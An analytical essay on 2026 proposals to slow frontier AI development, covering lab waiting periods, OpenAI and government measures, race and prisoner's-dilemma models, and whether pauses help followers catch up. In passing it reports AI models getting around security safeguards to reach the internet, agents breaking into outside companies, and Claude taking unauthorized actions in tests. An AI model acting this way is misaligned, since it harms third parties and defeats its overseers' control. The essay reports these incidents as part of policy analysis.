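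He also wanted a federal law to be mainly a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas. A company that complied could still be sued for harm it caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed on both points, although he regarded Anthropic's own safety standards as "woefully inadequate".

### What Anthropic has done without a law

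Anthropic adopted its own 14-day waiting period. When a model advances the frontier, the company will not use it during that time for research aimed at making future models more capable, though its safety and security teams still can. Amodei called the wait an experiment that may grow longer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) took the gap between 14 days and the proposed 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure from investors and rivals.

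The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He supposed that six more generations of Claude would bring AI beyond human control, in which case six waits of 14 days would delay the disaster by 84 days. Even this is generous to Anthropic, because he assumed that all progress stops during each wait. If each new model instead made research 20% faster, the six waits would delay the disaster by about 14 days in total.

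Each step might be larger than that. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. But that figure covers all the help AI gives, while a waiting period withholds only what the newest model adds. At 14 days, the rule mostly tests whether a company can run such a scheme.

The delay to the next model matters more. Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. It wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" when US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

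A six-week delay is substantial compared with those gaps but small compared with the time he said safety needs. At the average rate since September 2024, six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly a fifth of the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Anthropic would need almost nine such delays to gain even one year of the "extra year or two" he hoped for in September.

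Anthropic also took several steps that do not directly slow research:

- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm.
- It let METR begin work as an embedded evaluator.
- It restricted the computing clusters that hold its most sensitive models, and it found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.
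- It moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

The staff moves may well slow Anthropic more than the 14-day wait does, because they take experienced people away from building the next model for longer than two weeks. The moves are also harder for a rival to check or copy. All of these steps are voluntary, and Anthropic can reverse them.

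### What OpenAI has proposed

OpenAI asked Congress for binding rules two days before Amodei's September essay. It wanted mandatory testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations that a model must pass before deployment, with requirements that depend on the model's capabilities, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). This overlaps a good deal with Amodei's testing principle, but the checks come before deployment, so they would not slow the training of a model for internal use.

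OpenAI's later proposals do concern the pace of development. On 23 November, Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki, who had signed the July statement, wanted industry limits based partly on a measurement called perplexity. A week later, hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

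Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For a text of *N* pieces, in which the model gave each actual next piece *x* the probability *p*, the standard formula is:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely continuations. Lower is better. A perplexity limit would be more precise than anything the 2023 letter gave labs. Perplexity is another form of the loss that OpenAI forecast for GPT-4, so a developer could estimate before a training run whether the model would cross the limit.

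Perplexity has some of the old problems as a shared limit. Developers would have to test their models on the same text, which none of the models had seen in training, and adjust for differences in how the models divide text into pieces. Further training can also make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text. A score for predicting text does not measure how smart a model is relative to people, which is what Altman and Brockman say they want to limit. Perplexity could be one input to a threshold, as Pachocki suggested, but it would be a poor threshold on its own.

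Downes (2026), in a short commentary that shares the essay's title, *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. His suspicion is reasonable, because evolving limits can always be raised. Parekh pointed out that Altman and Brockman name no enforcer, while Amodei wants Congress to create an agency that can stop a training run. The contrast between the two November essays is fair, but it leaves out OpenAI's September request for mandatory rules. OpenAI seems to want government to check models before deployment, but has not said who should enforce limits on how capable they become.

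OpenAI also disclosed that it had delayed training its most powerful models in September. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that it did so because an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. Both companies have now held back training for safety, which no leading lab announced it would do in response to the 2023 letter. Neither delay was part of an agreement, and neither company had to prove anything to its rivals.

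### What governments have done

The US government has already shown that it can stop a frontier model from reaching customers. In June 2026, according to Parekh, it took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. Those measures affected the sale of finished models but did not prevent either company from training new ones.

Despite the hostile response in September, the White House has taken up parts of Amodei's plan. The heads of the AI companies signed the White House's Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. During a state visit in September, the White House also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help the two governments respond to an accident, but it does not limit what either country builds.

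States have done more of the lawmaking. California passed its frontier AI law, SB 53, in 2025, and New York has a similar one. Amodei wants to strengthen both, and SB 53 already contains some of the risk assessment requirements he favors for released models. President Trump signed an order in 2025 to curtail state AI laws, but states have continued to pass them.

Congress has not enacted anything like Amodei's five principles. Democrats won both houses in the November midterms and take control in January, and Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill, which Trump would still have to sign. For now, no measure described here requires an American agency to enforce a waiting period or to block training at a set capability threshold, and the only limits of that kind are ones the companies have set for themselves.

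### The proposals side by side

The column for Amodei combines his two essays.

| | 2023 letter | July 2026 statement | Amodei's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Labs racing to build models beyond GPT-4 | The prospect of automated AI research | Recursive self-improvement and the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident |
| Scope | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4, at all labs | "Automated AI development", worldwide | Training, internal use and release of models at or near the frontier |
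| Duration | At least six months | Unspecified | No end date; a 60–90 day wait for each much stronger model |
| Enforcement | Voluntary, with a government moratorium as the fallback | None yet; the request is for tools | Embedded evaluators and a power to block training or release |
| Who decides | Labs and outside experts, or governments if labs fail to act | Unspecified | A qualified government agency, once a law creates the power |

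## Why a company will not slow down alone

Both letters rest on the same premise about competition: each company would prefer that everyone slowed down, but none will do it by itself. As a numbered argument, it runs:

1. Every leading company would rather that all of them slowed down than that all of them raced.
2. A company that slows down while the others race does worse than if it had raced too.
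3. A company that races while the others slow down does better than if it had slowed down with them.
4. No company can tell in time whether the others have slowed down.
5. So every company races, though all of them would prefer a joint slowdown.

Many statements by executives support premise 1, most visibly the September endorsements described in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Altman had already talked to OpenAI's staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals. But *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) found that some other tech leaders resented the suggestion that they needed outside help to keep their AI safe. Even Altman and Brockman credit commercial competition with driving progress and helping to prevent a concentration of power.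 The premise is probably true of several leading companies, but applying it to all of them goes too far.

Premise 2 is much more convincing for a long slowdown than for a short one. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation it wanted. If rivals are a few months behind, a year's halt would surely change the front-runner, but a two-week halt might not. Rivals also sometimes copy a cautious step instead of exploiting it. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the day Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment.

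Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks people underestimate it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. But he is not a neutral judge of his own strategy, and hosting evaluators slows a lab only a little, while copying a long delay would slow it far more.

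Premise 3 depends on how an executive weighs the benefit of leading against the danger. Anthropic warned in June that whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". Recursive self-improvement makes a lead more valuable, because the leader can use its models to build better ones. It also increases the danger, because those models may be harder to control. An executive who thinks disaster is unlikely will focus mostly on the benefit.

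Premise 4 is largely true today. Anthropic pointed out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and that their inputs have many other uses. Embedded evaluators would help with the companies that let them in.

### A two-lab example

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses the standard name for this problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off than they could have been. Suppose there are only two labs, A and B, and a single number captures everything each cares about, including profit and safety:

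| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If lab B slows, lab A gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. Racing is better for each lab whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by slowing. Trust doesn't fix this, because a lab that was certain its rival would slow down would still gain by racing.

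Now cut the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. If B slows, A does better by slowing too, since 3 beats 2.5. Neither lab has a reason to abandon a joint slowdown once it is in one. But if B races, A still prefers to race, so a joint race is stable as well. What A should do now depends on the probability *p* that B will slow. Slowing is better for A when:

$$3p + 1(1-p) > 2.5p + 2(1-p), \quad \text{which means} \quad p > \tfrac{2}{3}$$

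A lab that is 60% confident its rival will slow down should still race, even though it would prefer that both slowed. If each lab can verify that the other has slowed, that confidence rises close to 100% and the joint slowdown holds.

Verification can also lower the payoff from racing alone. With the payoffs in the original table, if B caught A racing a quarter of the way through the period and then raced too, A would get 4 for a quarter of the time and 2 for the rest, an average of 2.5. B would average 1.75 instead of 1. A lab would then need to be only one-third confident that its rival would slow down to risk doing so itself. If B took more than half the period to notice, A would again gain by cheating.

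This assumes that the other lab can still respond effectively after it catches the cheating. If recursive self-improvement let the cheating lab build a decisive lead in that first quarter, the other lab would find out too late to respond.

### Anthropic's conditional offer

Anthropic's June offer was an attempt to solve this problem. If systems existed to verify what other developers were doing, it wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", as long as others at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, described this as a market leader publicly stating that it was prepared to halt development of its most lucrative products. Antitrust law determines whether competitors may exchange such promises.

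A conditional pledge is better than a plain promise to slow down because it protects the lab that makes it. Anthropic would never get the payoff of 1 for slowing alone, and its rival could never get the 4 for racing alone. If checking were immediate, the rival could choose only between slowing together for 3 and racing together for 2, so it should slow down even in the original game.

The weakness of this offer is that two labs could make identical pledges, each wait for the other to move, and keep racing without either breaking its word. To avoid this, they would need to agree on a starting point. Anthropic acknowledged that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it didn't propose any.

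It also wanted several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. Each additional lab that has to take part makes the pledge harder to trigger. If each of five labs independently had a 90% chance of complying, there would be a 59% chance that all five complied. With ten labs, the chance would fall to 35%.

Anthropic's offer was a statement of intent ("We expect that we would"), and it required nothing of the company at the time because the verification systems did not exist. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that Anthropic's argument "reads a lot like lip service". Mowshowitz made a related objection to the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of its models. He wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the new version left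 "no commitments, only statements of intent".

By September Amodei was willing to start with fewer participants. He proposed that companies in democracies slow down together by no more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China. The proposal makes a first agreement much more likely but limits how long a slowdown can last.

### Racing to the Precipice

The numbers in the two-lab example are assumptions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model that shows where the pressure to cut corners might come from and what makes it worse. It works like this:

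- Several teams, *n* in total, race to build the first very powerful AI. Only the winner's AI matters.
- Each team has a capability *c*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and *μ*. It chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so caution costs speed.
- The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*. Every team gets 0 in a disaster.
- If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − *e*. The number *e* is the teams' enmity, from 0 to 1. At 0, nobody minds losing. At 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

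The model then finds the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team could gain by changing only its own. If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses:

$$s = \frac{\mu}{ne}$$

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1. A larger *μ* makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skimping on safety. Doubling the number of teams halves their safety level, unless the formula had put them above the maximum to begin with.

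The more surprising result concerns information. The paper's general conclusion is that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities. Setting enmity to 1 and *μ* to 2 gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
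| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak has to take risks with safety to have a chance of winning. A leading team that sees a rival close behind has to cut its precautions to stay in front. Teams that don't know how they compare with their rivals can't adjust their risks in this way.

The percentages are not forecasts, and the direction of the effect can change with other settings. If enmity is very low and each team knows only its own capability, an extra team can slightly reduce the danger. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can be more cautious and still win.

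Verification gives companies information about each other. In the model, the dangerous information is about capability, but a joint slowdown depends on information about conduct. An evaluator who confirmed that a lab had stopped a training run, without revealing how good its unreleased models were, would give the labs what they need to cooperate and little that would intensify the race. Capability would be harder to keep private under a system of capability thresholds, since blocking a model reveals roughly how capable it is.

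The model also gives a reason to think a company might slow down alone. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. The leader therefore gives up some of its lead to be more cautious, even without an agreement. Doubling its lead doubles its safety level, up to that maximum, while in a close race the level is almost zero.

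The biggest omission in describing AI competition as a winner-take-all race is that companies compete more than once. They release models every few months, sell to customers who can leave, and can face lawsuits when something goes wrong. The description fits the last stage of recursive self-improvement, if that happens, reasonably well, but not an ordinary year in the industry.

### When companies can cooperate

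Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) were more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They treated the competition over safety as a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each has a reason not to, and asked what makes cooperation more likely. Their five factors correspond closely to the two-lab example:

- High trust: each company is confident that the others will cooperate. This is the probability *p*.
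- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth a lot. This is the 3.
- Low exposure: cooperating while others do not costs little. Raising the 1 would help.
- Low advantage: exploiting others' cooperation gains little. Cutting the 4 to 2.5 did this.
- Shared downside: it is very bad for everyone if nobody cooperates. Lowering the 2 would help.

They suggested that companies work together on shared research problems, open more of their development to outside oversight, and correct misconceptions about the race that make rivals seem more hostile than they are. These measures mostly build trust. Trust is enough once the payoff for racing alone falls to 2.5, but it doesn't help while that payoff is still 4, so companies strongly tempted to cheat must also face quick detection or a penalty.

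The summer's incidents probably contributed more to the fifth factor than any meeting could have. OpenAI's agents broke into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and Altman said on a podcast afterwards that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

### Sacks's reply

David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, thinks the companies can slow down without government help. Late on 12 September he told Anthropic and OpenAI to pace the frontier themselves. He argued that they were the frontier, so the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he refused them an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and an approval process that would supersede product liability. Berkowitz quotes him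 as saying that if they didn't act, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

He has a serious point about incentives. A company that ships a dangerous product can lose customers and end up in court, so the payoff from racing may be much lower than 4. In an interview summarized by Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site, he called product safety a company's basic duty and said it was no reason to ask the government for favors. Constantin noted that the European Union will apply strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026, which strengthens the incentive there.

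Liability works best for harms that a company could pay for. Hugging Face could sue OpenAI. Anthropic, which investors valued at $965 billion in May, might even be able to pay for the damage from the botnet that Amodei fears, which would run to hundreds of billions of dollars. But if Anthropic caused $5 trillion of damage, it could pay for less than a fifth of it at that valuation. If people lost control of AI altogether, nobody could collect damages. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also argued that markets and liability give companies reasons to behave responsibly but may not be enough.

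In the same interview, Sacks called the frontier a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI, which would make an agreement fairly easy. His description omits Google, which was close enough to the frontier for Hassabis's endorsement to matter, so it makes an agreement look easier than it would be. An agreement between two companies to stop is a joint slowdown, so his suggestion does not show that either would have a good reason to stop alone.

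He also spent that Saturday promoting the argument that a slowdown lets adversaries catch up. If he is right, a company has a strong reason not to slow down alone. Perhaps he expected the companies to refuse and meant his reply mainly as a test of their sincerity. It was a good test, because a company that really fears its own models should be willing to give up something without a waiver.

### Labs that slowed down alone

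OpenAI had already held back training before Sacks's challenge. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in mid-August some of its largest runs were still on hold while it installed new controls, according to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. It also moved resources into safety, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. The new controls include monitoring tools that alert safety staff within 30 minutes to worrying behavior by a model and trigger an automatic pause if the staff cannot resolve it in that time (Fortune, 2026).

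Anthropic also paused some training after Claude took unauthorized actions during tests. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing new features. Pretraining researchers switched to safeguards and security. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) also reported that teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old jobs, but that neither company was stopping.

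These pauses followed incidents at the companies themselves, so they are good evidence for Sacks's view that a lab has its own reasons to be careful. They are weaker evidence on whether a lab would slow down because of a danger that mostly threatens other people. Anthropic's delay of its next model from November to January is a better test of that, since Amodei said no incident had prompted it. OpenAI's separate delay in September followed another breach by an internal model, so it is no better a test than the earlier pauses.

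Slowing down has done little visible commercial damage to OpenAI or Anthropic so far. Siddiqui reported in September that demand for OpenAI's new Astra model was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Anthropic began moving product engineers in April, yet its annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August, according to figures in Kahn. Both companies might have grown faster without the interruptions.

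The cost of a training delay also comes later. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells. At August's rate, the company earns about $7.5 billion in six weeks. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10%, getting it six weeks late would cost about $750 million in sales, plus any sales to customers who left for a rival's better model. $750 million is a lot of money, but Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). It announced the delay eleven days after its shares began trading.

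OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026. Altman said that it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. OpenAI can still sell shares later, though the delay will be expensive if investors become less enthusiastic. Lotz reported that both companies acknowledge that slowing down hurts them competitively, but did not estimate by how much.

These halts all lasted weeks or a few months, and most covered only part of a company's work. They fit the race model's prediction that a leader will give up some of its lead for safety. If a company stopped for the extra year Amodei wants while its rivals were only a few months behind, it would lose its whole lead and have to keep waiting as they passed it.

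## The catch-up argument: does slowing the leaders help those behind them?

The catch-up argument predicts that the leading companies would lose ground even if they all slowed down together. In premises, it runs:

1. A limit set at the frontier stops only the developers who have reached it.
2. Developers behind the frontier keep working below the limit at their usual speed.
3. The leaders make no progress during the pause that they can use afterwards.
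4. So each month of the pause takes a month off the lag.

The limit in the 2023 letter fits this description, because it left most developers much room to grow. The argument is weaker on how fast the followers would advance, since that may depend on learning from the leaders' new models. It also assumes that the leaders would be idle, when they could keep buying chips and doing research.

### A formula for the lag

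A simple formula takes both complications into account:

$$\text{gap afterwards} = \max(0,\ L - rP) + s$$

*L* is the leaders' lead in months before the pause, and *P* is the length of the pause. The followers' speed, *r*, is a fraction of the leaders' normal speed, so followers with *r* = 1 make a month of progress every month. The last term, *s*, is the number of months of progress that the leaders store up in chips and research while paused. As an illustration, take a nine-month lead and a six-month pause:

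| Followers' speed (*r*) | Stored progress (*s*) | Gap afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 3 months |
| 0.5, because they have fewer new models to copy | None | 6 months |
| 1 | 4 months | 7 months |

The zero applies only if followers must also stop at the limit. Otherwise, *L* − *rP* can become negative, meaning the followers have moved ahead. The formula also leaves out whatever followers store up after they reach the limit, so it overstates the leaders' advantage after a long pause.

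Pausing the leaders does not normally make followers any faster. Followers reach the leaders' present level no sooner than they would have without the pause, and the lag shrinks only because the leaders have stopped advancing. The exception would be if investors and researchers left the paused companies for the followers, which could push *r* above 1.

Stored progress protects the leaders' position, but it also cancels part of the delay. In the last row of the table, the frontier ends up only two months behind where it would have been, and the leaders lose two months of their lead. Whenever *r* is 1, each month of real delay shortens the lead by a month until followers reach the limit. Leaders can gain more delay than they lose in lead only if followers also slow down, so the trade-off depends heavily on *r*.

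### How far behind the followers are

The nine-month lead in the example is close to OpenAI's lead in 2023. Google announced Gemini Ultra, its answer to GPT-4, almost nine months after GPT-4 came out. Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus after almost twelve months, and Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, the first open-weight model in roughly the same class, after sixteen. Open-weight developers caught up with GPT-4o more quickly. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, found that DeepSeek V3 matched it in December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released it.

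The lag has not shrunk steadily since then. Epoch AI found an average lag of about three months for open-weight models in October 2025 and four months the following May. Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, an essay by Dan Wang for the Hoover Institution, puts American labs six to nine months ahead of Chinese labs, in line with Epoch AI's seven-month average for that gap.

The measured lag depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 8 to 10 months behind when the test questions were private but only 4 to 6 months behind when they were public, probably because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. The private figure is probably the better guide to what a follower's model can do on new problems. According to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds*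 (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute found a lag of 4 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's later estimate is close to that, at 6 to 7 months.

Some measures make the gap look much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported a Stanford finding that the best American and Chinese models were 2.7% apart in performance. scaling01 noted that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published. Neither number converts into months, because a gap of 2.7% could take a week or a year to close, depending on how fast scores are rising.

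Even a lag in months can mislead, because most estimates are backward-looking. When Epoch AI put the open-weight lag at four months, the capability gap was 8 points on its index. Epoch AI measured the frontier's long-run pace at 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points takes almost seven months. Followers therefore had about seven months of normal progress to make up, so seven is a better value for *L* than four.

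### How fast the followers would move

Epoch AI's scores also give a rough estimate of *r*. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 142.2 in May 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 the following April. That is about 10.5 points a year, or three-quarters of the frontier's pace. Each score has a margin of error of several points, so the true value of *r* could easily be 0.5 or 1.

This estimate comes from a period when the leaders kept releasing better models. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant gap for pacing is the one that would exist if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into a homegrown part, which comes from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers, purchased training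 environments, help from American models and distillation. A pause would shrink some of these American sources but not the homegrown part.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), who writes for the research group Forethought, gives a way to estimate the homegrown part. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart. Research speed rises less than proportionally with compute, so the American lab's research might be 1.9 times as fast when both have equally capable models. A Chinese lab relying on its own resources would then have an *r* of about 0.53.

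If that is right, Chinese developers owe a fair amount of their present speed to having someone ahead of them. But a pause would not remove all of this help, because followers could still learn from published research, from seeing that something is possible, and from studying the leaders' existing models.

#### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A follower sends a leader's model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to produce such answers from scratch.

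In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude through more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic competes with all three, and its figures don't measure how much the copying helped them. DeepSeek's small share is a reason to doubt that distillation explains most of China's progress, unless DeepSeek copied more heavily from other companies.

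tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may matter a lot and is relatively fixable. A leader can block suspicious accounts or hold back its best models. Anthropic's pause on the general release of new frontier models also leaves its rivals with less to copy.

A pause on training would take time to have the same effect. On the day it began, a follower seven months behind would still have seven months' worth of better models to learn from. Its speed would probably stay high at first and fall as it approached the leaders' level, so setting *r* at 0.5 for the whole pause is optimistic. Distillation is much less useful once there is no better model to copy, so it helps followers catch up much more than it helps them overtake the leaders.

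Theft is a more serious problem, because stolen weights could wipe out the lead in a day whatever the value of *r*. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if rivals can take it by copying or stealing, and adds that the labs are not on track to secure themselves against a state. The risk of theft is a reason for pacing as well as against it, since the labs could use the extra time to improve their security.

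### Progress stored up during a pause

Stored progress is usually called overhang. Suppose a leader cannot start a large training run for six months but keeps receiving chips and testing ideas on small models. When the pause ends, it can use them all at once, and its capability jumps because it skips the intermediate models it would otherwise have built.

OpenAI made a version of this argument in February 2023. It suggested that developing advanced AI sooner could make the transition more gradual, partly because there would be less unused computing power at that point. If that is correct, a pause could replace several small advances with one large one, which would be harder to prepare for.

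There are good reasons to expect a smaller overhang. Large models can behave in ways that developers can't predict from small ones, as when GPT-4 reversed the trend on Hindsight Neglect. A developer that trains only small models therefore misses some lessons. Companies also pay for chips with revenue from their models and money from investors who expect better ones. A six-month pause might not affect orders already placed, but a pause of several years probably would.

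The most specific estimates are in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, modeled the six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run. It estimated that if research continues during those six weeks, the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Even if the true figure were twice as high, the company would still make almost 90% of the progress it would have lost in a complete six-week stop.

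By the AI Futures Project's figures, Anthropic would need nearly 150 such delays to gain a year, compared with almost nine if each delay stopped all progress. This would also explain why Anthropic is unlikely to lose much of its lead because of the delay.

The same group expects restrictions on research to have a much larger effect. It estimates that if a company kept to Anthropic's 14-day waiting period throughout the phase of rapid self-improvement, full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. These estimates are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty, and nobody has tested them against a real pause. It is still plausible that leaders who stop only their largest training runs can store up far more research progress than leaders who also slow their research.

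Some of the research the 2023 letter encouraged during the pause would also have helped with the next model. The premise that leaders gain nothing during a pause was therefore probably false for the pause the Future of Life Institute requested.

### Who would catch up

People who make the catch-up argument often mean different followers. A domestic start-up, an open-weight developer and a foreign rival can all narrow the gap with the leaders, but a government has very different powers over each, and the consequences of each catching up also differ.

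#### Domestic start-ups, and Elon Musk

Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had incorporated X.AI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the letter's date. After newspapers reported the filing in mid-April, critics accused him of wanting OpenAI to stop so that he could catch up. He announced the company, by then called xAI, on 12 July and released its first model, Grok, in November.

The dates make the suspicion reasonable, but they do not prove Musk's motive. He had been warning about AI for almost a decade, and Tegmark says he had no part in drafting the letter. Other people's reasons for signing also do not depend on his.

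The pause would have done little for xAI in any case. If it had started on the date of the letter, it would have ended on 22 September, before xAI had released anything, and the first Grok was still weaker than GPT-4 in xAI's own tests. A company starting from nothing has such a large *L* that six months makes little difference. An open-ended pause would have helped it much more.

xAI caught up without a pause. In July 2025, 28 months after Musk incorporated the company, Grok 4 scored 147.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's o3, released twelve weeks earlier, had scored 147.3, according to Epoch AI. Few start-ups could repeat this, because Musk had enough money to train Grok 4 with about 24 times GPT-4's estimated compute.

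A domestic start-up has to obey the same law as the leaders. If the government sets a limit at the frontier, the start-up can reach it but cannot legally pass it. This makes the domestic industry more competitive, which many people would welcome, but having more developers at the frontier may also increase the danger.

#### Open-weight developers

When an open-weight developer catches up with the leaders, anyone who downloads its model gains the same capabilities and can remove its safeguards. The best open-weight model's lag is therefore roughly the time between a leader developing a dangerous capability and the public being able to use it without restrictions.

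A recent example shows how useful that time can be. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates. Epoch AI reported that it did so for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders with access to the closed models had six or seven months to find and fix such weaknesses before an open model could exploit them.

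A pause by the leaders would let GLM-5.3's successors catch up with the models that defenders use, although it would not make those successors arrive any sooner. Defenders would lose their advantage in model quality, but they might still have more computing power and earlier access to the code. The pause would also delay the even more dangerous capabilities that the leaders would have developed next, which open-weight developers could then have copied.

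A government can limit open-weight developers in its own territory. The US government could stop Amazon from training a more powerful Ergo, for example, but has no such authority over Moonshot or Z.ai. It also cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Hardware requirements give only limited protection. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware caught up with frontier models within a year.

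#### China

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told the Australian Financial Review in April 2023 that he opposed a six-month pause because it would "simply benefit China". The Future of Life Institute answered that six months was too short for others to catch up. Both could be right, because a pause that cut a nine-month lead to three months would benefit China without letting it catch up.

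Leavy (2026) raised the objection again in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, four days after Amodei's 2026 essay calling for pacing appeared. But Amodei shares much of the concern. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes him as writing that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if they avoided those risks, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

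He also thinks the leaders are moving too fast, so he faces a difficult choice. He proposes that companies in democracies slow down by no more than their lead. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he described an easier case, in which the United States had a two-year lead and could perhaps spend six months making its systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were evenly matched, he said, there would be "no options".

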